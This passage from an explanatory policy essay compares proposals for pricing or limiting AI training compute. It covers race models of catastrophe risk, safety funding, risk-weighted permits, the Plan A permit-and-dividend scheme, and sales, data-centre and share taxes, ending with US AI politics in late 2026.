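A refund can also speed up the race by keeping another developer in it. With the prize still worth 3B, Gan finds hurdles of 5.0%, 8.3% and 10.6% for two, three and four developers. Research rises from 11% of compute with two developers to 50% with three and 95% with four, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%.

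Keeping an extra developer in the race can outweigh the benefit of an equal refund. If the third developer would close without its 0.5B refund, the refund turns a two-developer race with a 5.0% hurdle into a three-developer race with a 6.75% hurdle, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to about 65%.

The result depends partly on how an extra developer changes the risk. Gan's baseline divides the same total hazard among more developers, so each cares less about its share. If each developer instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the formula gives hurdles of 7.5%, 8.3% and 8.0%. Research then changes much less as developers join, but total risk still rises in Gan's calculations because there are more developers.

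Paying one developer to slow down achieves much less than a rule that applies to every developer. In the baseline, if one developer reduces research to 0.06% of compute, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57%, achieving 27% of the improvement from a rule that covers all three.

A government could also use the money to pay developers to publish what they learn. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk its research added. In Gan's model, developers would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, publication would be delayed, companies would keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use what was published. A partial scheme might speed up the companies the levy didn't cover.

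### Does safety funding reduce the risk?

A government could require developers to spend their refunds on safety. Like the 40% refund on approved safety spending described earlier, this can leave the full levy on each unit of training compute. But better safety may lead developers to race faster, and the levy may reduce the compute they use for safety.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study that second problem. Developers in their model buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which helps prevent a disaster. Three numbers describe the trade-off:

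- α is the percentage by which safety improves with 1% more safety compute.
- β is the percentage by which performance improves with 1% more performance compute.
- θ is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%.

If a developer uses 1% more compute for both safety and performance, safety changes by about α − θβ percent. A higher compute price leads developers to buy less for both. If the developers are identical, the higher price therefore raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β, meaning that using more compute for performance reduces safety by more than the same percentage increase in safety compute raises it.

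Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the chance of avoiding disaster is 75%, and a levy leads a developer to halve both kinds of compute. That chance rises to about 78% if θ is 1.5, but falls to about 72% if θ is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues note that there is much less research on how compute improves safety than on how it improves performance, so it is hard to know which case is more realistic. If regulators can identify safety compute, exempting it from the levy should help in either case.

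They also study cheaper compute for a single developer, which is similar to a refund for each unit it uses. A large enough subsidy can make the chance of disaster as small as the government likes, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy may increase the chance of disaster, because the race stays close and the developer uses the cheaper compute to improve performance.

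Subsidising the most cautious developer doesn't reliably solve this. Its rivals may cut corners to keep up, and it may not be able to offset the added risk. In some cases, it is safer to subsidise the less cautious developer, because a comfortable lead reduces its need to rush and its cautious rival won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by solving the model for many sets of numbers, but didn't prove them in general. The result for large subsidies also assumes that developers value performance only for winning. If they want powerful AI sooner for its own sake, even a company without serious rivals may keep rushing.

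### Safer systems can encourage faster research

Gan examines the other problem by requiring every developer to put a larger share of compute into safety:

| Compute used for safety | Compute used for research by racing developers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% |

Safety work reduces the danger of moving quickly, so developers speed up. If they had kept research at 50% while raising safety to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would be about 46% under the formulas. Faster research therefore cancels about a quarter of the improvement. Gan finds that when safety research becomes more productive, faster racing similarly cancels 26–34% of the gain.

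The last row also shows a weakness in the model. Customer revenue doesn't affect developers' payoffs, so they use all their compute for research and safety and leave none for customers. A real company would need that revenue and would probably speed up less. Even in the model, safety funding reduces risk substantially, but adding a limit on speed reduces it much further. With 25% of compute on safety, a common rule on research brings the chance of catastrophe down to 4%. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

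### Which chips should go to safety?

The effect of safety funding also depends on where developers get the extra compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In the paper, a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long progress may be delayed, and tries to minimize the chance of a catastrophe within those limits.

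Suppose customers can lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the dangerous period. If all the extra safety compute is taken from those services, safety's share of compute can rise from 5% to 14.8% while research stays at 50%. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to about 51%, because early findings protect all the later, more dangerous models.

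From that starting point, moving a unit of compute to safety research reduces hazard by 25% more if it comes from capability research than if it comes from customers, because slower capability progress gives safety research more time. But slower progress also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that research would no longer need after the race. In the baseline, it is better to take the compute from customers if they could use more than 63.5% of all compute after the race. Below that share, some should come from capability research too.

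The answer changes if developers already put most of their compute into research. Gan finds that when research takes more than about 64% of compute, capability research should lose compute no matter how much customers could use later. Anthropic may be above that level, since compute for paying customers made up at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, according to its accounts. But the remaining 73% or more includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%.

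A levy on research compute would push developers in the same direction. Suppose the levy is $0.5 million per unit of compute and applies to safety research too. Moving a unit from serving customers to safety research adds $0.5 million to the developer's bill, while moving one from capability research adds nothing. If safety research is exempt, moving a unit from serving customers adds nothing, and moving one from capability research saves $0.5 million. In both cases, the levy makes it $0.5 million a unit cheaper to take compute for safety from capability research than from serving customers.

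Labelling capability work as safety research would remove this advantage. A refund for safety research that also makes models more capable could pay developers to move faster. In one set of Gan's tests, a regulator that fixed the compute shares in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest risk it could have achieved with full knowledge of how safety research worked. When safety research also advanced capability, the gap reached 5.9 points. The model covers a single developer, without rivals' reactions, so it can't show how much such a refund would speed up a race.

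## What do current proposals do with the money?

Most current proposals would spend the money on safety work, poorer countries or the general public, so they avoid the kind of refund that cancels a levy. Bornstein and Bedi's free allowances for inference and Alberta's credit against income tax are exceptions. A more common weakness is that the charge falls on something other than training, such as chips, sales or company shares, which gives developers little reason to train less.

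### Levies aimed at training

A 2023 proposal for "data taxation" used a formula based on a model's training data. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer could halve a tax on tokens alone by halving the data and doubling the parameters, while using the same amount of compute. The larger model would cost more to run, which limits how far a developer would take this. A tax on tokens multiplied by parameters would amount to an ordinary compute levy.

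Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, suggested a tax on training runs that rises steeply with their size. As an illustration, suppose the tax on a run of x units is $0.001 million × x², and compute again costs $1 million a unit:

| Size of run | Tax | Average tax per unit | Tax on the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $10 million | $0.1 million | $0.2 million |
| 500 units | $250 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
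| 1,000 units | $1,000 million | $1 million | $2 million |

A tax like this keeps some of its effect under a refund that would cancel a flat levy. Suppose one developer makes a 500-unit run and pays $250 million in tax, while another makes five 100-unit runs and pays $50 million in total. If the government returns the $300 million in proportion to compute, each developer gets $150 million, or $0.3 million a unit. If neither developer considers its own effect on the refund rate, the net tax on the last unit of the large run is $0.7 million. On the last unit of a small run it is −$0.1 million, so the second developer receives a net subsidy for making its runs slightly bigger.

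The steep rate also makes splitting more rewarding. A developer that passed off a 500-unit run as five separate ones would save $200 million.

Charles Jones asked in 2025 whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research. Such a tax would be broader than one on training compute, because it would also cover chips that serve customers. Once a company has bought a chip and paid the tax, using it for another day of training adds no tax. While chips are scarce, suppliers would bear most of the cost and total compute would hardly change.

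That matters less if the aim is to raise money. A 1% tax on sales at the pace of Nvidia's latest quarter would raise about $4.6 billion a year, more than the $3.3 billion from the 50% training levy in the three-developer example. A government that mainly wants to fund safety research can do so with a low tax on a broad base, but that tax is unlikely to slow training much.

### Permits weighted by risk

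Joel Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026) proposes tradable permits for the compute used in "high-stakes" training runs. A regulator would use compute thresholds and signs of capability to decide which runs qualify, and would cap the total for each period. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and those with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits per unit of compute.

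The revenue from permit auctions would pay for audits, evaluation facilities and safety work in countries that lack them. Because the money doesn't go back to developers, their incentive to train less stays intact.

The risk weighting also gives them an incentive to improve their safeguards. If a developer's multiplier is m and a permit costs p, each unit of compute costs it mp in permits. At $0.5 million a permit, lowering the multiplier from 1 to 0.9 would save A about $167 million a year and C about $67 million on the compute they use under the cap. The largest developers would therefore gain the most.

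But the weighting also loosens the cap on compute. If the regulator issues 6,667 permits and every developer needs only 0.8 of a permit per unit, they can use 8,333 units. The table shows what happens when developers earn different multipliers:

| Multipliers | A uses | B uses | C uses | Total | Permit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 3,333 | 2,000 | 1,333 | 6,667 | $0.50 million |
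| 0.8 for everyone | 4,167 | 2,500 | 1,667 | 8,333 | $0.25 million |
| 0.5 for A, 1 for B and C | 4,648 | 2,606 | 1,737 | 8,991 | $0.15 million |
| Same, with only 4,810 permits | 3,713 | 1,772 | 1,181 | 6,667 | $0.69 million |

B and C train more in the third row than in the first, although their safeguards haven't improved, because A needs fewer permits and the permit price falls for everyone. Auction revenue also drops from $3.33 billion to about $1 billion, which would leave less for the audits.

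This may be acceptable if the multipliers are accurate. A unit with a multiplier of 0.5 would then carry half the risk, and the cap would limit total risk instead of total compute. Christoph cites bank capital rules as a precedent, since they require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. A regulator that also wanted to limit compute would have to issue fewer permits as developers' scores improved (see the last row).

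Christoph relies on random audits and rising penalties instead of monitoring every run. Suppose hiding one unit of compute saves a developer a $0.5 million permit, and an audit has a 10% chance of finding it. To deter this, the penalty has to be at least $5 million for each hidden unit, or $2.5 billion for a 500-unit run. Christoph thinks compute is easy to count because cloud companies already record how many hours each customer uses a chip, but those records don't show whether the chip was training a model or answering questions.

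Christoph acknowledges several of these problems, including the difficulty of defining high-stakes runs and the temptation to split them, but argues that an imperfect price is better than none. Albrecht's case against compute taxes implies that no price would be better, at least if training benefits outsiders more than it harms them.

### Plan A's permits and dividend

The most detailed proposal is "Plan A" in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes the plan through a story about the next 14 years, but presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way. Other countries join them, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040.

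Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes a scenario in which governments limit the growth of computing power and robots, auction permits for both, and use the proceeds to pay a citizen's dividend. Total production of robots and compute can grow no more than fourfold a year. The US cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion "H100-equivalents", each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Demand is so strong that a robot permit costs around $200,000.

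If the United States sold all 80 million robot permits at that price in one year, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. The dividend in the scenario is $45,000 that year, so robot permits alone could pay for it. If permits lasted for years and the government sold only the 60 million new ones, it would raise $12 trillion, or about $35,000 a person. Compute permits would raise more money in either case. The dividend later reaches $1 million a year and then $10 million by 2040, according to the podcast Buying Into the Singularity, which interviewed two of the plan's authors.

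The compute cap is far too high to limit training by itself. At 40% of their peak speed, 5 billion H100s would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP per second, enough to do a year's training for A, B and C in under an hour and a half. Plan A limits training through other rules. Governments prohibit very rapid progress driven by AI that does its own research, and in the mid-2030s they pause development at AI that outperforms top human experts. Developers also have to publish how they train their models, which reduces what any of them can gain by racing.

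A permit covers a chip regardless of how its owner uses it, so the permit price affects training only by making all compute more expensive. The dividend doesn't weaken that effect, because citizens get the money whether or not a particular developer trains another model.

The growth limit makes a large difference to the price. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, describes a cap on growth of one doubling a year instead of fourfold production growth. To compare the two rates, suppose both limits start from 10,000 units, permits last a year, and the three developers' demand grows fivefold a year. After three years they would want 1.25 million units at the original price of $1 million:

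| Limit on growth | Units allowed after three years | Permit price | Revenue that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 640,000 | $0.95 million | $610 billion |
| Twofold a year | 80,000 | $14.6 million | $1,170 billion |

The tighter cap raises more money here because this example is based on developers spending the same total whatever the price, which could easily be wrong. If demand had an elasticity of 2 and developers would use 10,000 units without a cap, a cap of 1,000 units would raise $2.2 billion and a looser cap of 2,500 would raise $2.5 billion. A government could then pay a larger dividend by allowing more compute.

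In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and the rest depend heavily on the dividend. If a looser cap meant more money, voters would have a strong reason to ask for one. A government could protect the cap by fixing it for several years in advance or by saving part of the revenue in good years.

### Objections to Plan A

Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does happen. Semafor compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and hoped that others would make it more compelling.

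Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects many other objections. Some critics think superintelligence isn't coming soon, in which case there is no reason to slow down. Others say that neither the United States nor China would ever agree, or that controls on compute would lead to an authoritarian state. Mowshowitz doesn't endorse the plan as written but thinks it deserves serious work.

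One of those objections is that the economic forecasts are far too optimistic. Mowshowitz thinks the plan could survive much slower growth. Slower growth could still shrink or eliminate the dividend. If a robot permit sold for $20,000 instead of $200,000, each American would receive about $4,700 from the 80 million permits. If companies wanted fewer robots than the cap allowed, the permits would be worth nothing, and people who had already lost their jobs would need support from ordinary taxes.

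Countries would also disagree over the size of each one's cap. Caps based on existing robots would favour China, which has more of them than the United States, and caps based on population would reduce its lead. Established and new companies have the same dispute over free allowances, but a regulator can settle theirs, whereas none has authority over the two governments.

Tom Davidson, another critic, worries that if the agreement collapses after years of growth in compute, companies could race with many times more chips than they had before. The plan would address this by putting new data centres where a rival government can destroy them, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A company that might lose its chips this way would pay less for a permit, so the safeguard would also reduce the dividend.

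*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan covers compute monitoring in detail but gives almost no detail on how governments would decide which uses to allow. An auction can't make that decision, because it gives the chips to the highest bidder, who may want them for the kind of training the agreement is supposed to prevent.

Séb Krier objects that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls this the opposite of the truth. For permits, the important question is how quickly governments could change the caps after a mistake. Frequent changes would help them correct errors but would also make permits riskier to buy and invite constant lobbying.

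### Limits that raise no money

Some treaty proposals would ban training runs above a fixed size, somewhere between one and 1,000 of the units in the three-developer example. A developer pays no more than before for each unit up to that limit, but can't buy more for the same run at any price.

These bans create scarcity but no permits that a government could sell, so they raise no revenue to compensate developers or to pay citizens who lose out from slower AI progress. The gains go to companies that already have strong models, especially those that trained them on more compute than the ceiling now allows.

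The AI Futures Project considered a nearly complete shutdown, which it calls Plan S. It preferred Plan A partly because it thought a shutdown would be politically unstable, while continued growth could fund a dividend for the public. Both plans need public support for many years. Plan A returns money to help keep that support, much as other schemes give developers free allowances, but the money goes to a much larger group. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he told Mowshowitz's readers that trying it might still convince world leaders to move to a shutdown.

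Kokotajlo also supports smaller steps, such as requiring AI companies to use at least 80% of their compute for customers, leaving no more than 20% for research and development. This limit works like a levy with a refund. Suppose A uses 5,000 units for research and 5,000 for customers, and both uses have a demand elasticity of 1. Under the rule, A's best choice is 2,000 units for research and 8,000 for customers. It would choose the same amounts if the government charged $1.5 million for each unit used for research and returned all the money as a subsidy of $0.375 million for each unit used for customers.

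Research falls by 60%, much more than under the $0.5 million levy, and A's total compute stays the same. The rule would be a big change for a company like Anthropic, which spends less than half of its compute budget on serving paying customers. It would also reward a company for labelling research as customer service. For every four units of compute a company added for customers, it could add one for research.

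### Taxes on sales, data centres and shares

Other proposals would raise money from AI without charging for training. They can still reduce training if they make a better model less profitable.

Irwin and colleagues propose their token tax to protect government budgets and living standards as AI replaces workers. With a 10% tax and no change in the price customers pay, a developer would keep about 91 cents of each dollar of sales. If all the benefits of training came from those sales, training in the example would fall by 9%, from 10,000 units to about 9,090. It would fall less if customers paid part of the tax and kept buying. A developer would owe nothing for using its own models for research, because it wouldn't be selling those tokens.

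The Australian Academy of Science has proposed a levy of 2.5% on revenue. If every country adopted one and developers bore all of it, the same calculation gives a fall of 2.5%, to 9,750 units. If only Australia adopted one, and Australian customers provided 2% of the developers' revenue, the fall would be 0.05%, or five units. A levy like this would let a country share in the profits of AI, but it would be too small to affect the pace of training.

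A tax on data centres, such as the one Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed in the United States, applies to both training models and serving customers. As with the GPU tax, developers would have no reason to shift chips away from training, and suppliers would probably absorb much of the tax while chips were scarce. Over several years, companies might build fewer data centres or build them in other countries.

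Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of AI, with companies paying in shares instead of cash. Oikonomikos Tachydromos, a Greek business newspaper, reported in July that the proposal was unlikely to become policy soon. It also mentioned unconfirmed reports that OpenAI had discussed offering the government a 5% stake.

A tax paid in shares takes part of a company's profit, after it has paid for compute. If A's profit is v(x) − cx and the public owns half the company, the other shareholders get

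½(v(x) − cx)

The same x maximises both the whole profit and half of it, so A would still use 5,000 units. Under a 50% levy on revenue, A would keep half of what each unit earned but pay the unit's full cost, so it would cut its use to 2,500 units.

Shares could still affect training in other ways. Developers raise much of their money from investors, who would pay less for new shares if they expected the government to take more later. The government could also use its votes to slow a company down, but every citizen with a share of the profits would have some reason to want the company to keep growing.

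### Law and politics in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no government appears to charge developers for each unit of training compute or to cap the total they use. Alberta's levy on data-centre equipment is probably the closest, but it isn't specific to training. The European Union's compute threshold carries no charge.

The most prominent recent agreement in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on September 29 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of oversight:

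- controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the company's board that makes sure problems are fixed

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should use. Audits and committees cost money, but most of that cost doesn't rise with the amount of compute used, so the accord gives developers little reason to train less.

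*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump promised not to limit AI development. He also said tech executives had agreed to win over communities near data centres by giving more money to local schools or helping to reduce energy costs. If companies made such payments for each new data centre, they would work like a small, informal tax on all compute, with the revenue going to nearby communities.

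In an Emerson College poll from July, 63% of Americans opposed data centres in or near their community and 27% supported them, Oikonomikos Tachydromos reported. Opposition had risen from 42% in December 2025. A tax on data centres may therefore be easier to pass than a training levy, though it would do less to slow training.

In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a stricter law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

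None of those measures puts a price on compute, but the waiting period would still reduce developers' expected value. In the baseline of Gan's race model, a developer that slowed down alone would lose about 2.75% of its expected value for each month of delay, or 5.5–8% over two to three months. If every developer waited equally long, none would fall behind, and each would lose only about 0.5–0.75%. The loss from a shared delay could therefore be small enough for developers to accept without compensation, as long as the delay covered all their serious rivals.

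Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to be at the top of the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but noted that it would still need Trump's signature. Without his signature, supporters would need two thirds of each house. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, has already called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

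Safety rules like Amodei's have support from some of the companies they would cover, which makes them a more likely starting point than a compute levy. Warren and Sanders will both be on the majority side in the new Senate, so their taxes may get a hearing too. The table compares the main proposals that charge for AI or limit training:

| Proposal | What it charges for or limits | Who pays first | Who gets the money | Incentive to train less |
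|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data taxation | Training data | Developers | Depends on the final design | Yes, but larger models could replace data |
| Mowshowitz's rising tax | Training runs, by size | Developers | Depends on the final design | Yes, strongest for large runs |
| Jones's GPU tax | AI chips | Chip buyers or sellers | Safety research | Weak while chips are scarce |
| Christoph's permits | Large training runs, weighted by risk | Developers | Audits and safety work in poorer countries | Yes, but better safety scores loosen the cap |
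| Plan A | Chips and robots | Their buyers | Citizens | Yes, but mainly through separate rules on training |
| Kokotajlo's 80/20 rule | Research share of compute | Nobody | Nobody | Strong, with a reward for serving customers |
| Treaty ceilings | Size of each run | Nobody | Nobody | Only at the ceiling |
| Token tax | AI sales | AI companies | Government | Small to moderate |
| Australian levy | Revenue | Companies | Government | Very small |
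| Warren's tax | Data centres | Data-centre companies | Government | Weak at first |
| Sanders's tax | Company shares | Shareholders | The public | None, unless it discourages investors |
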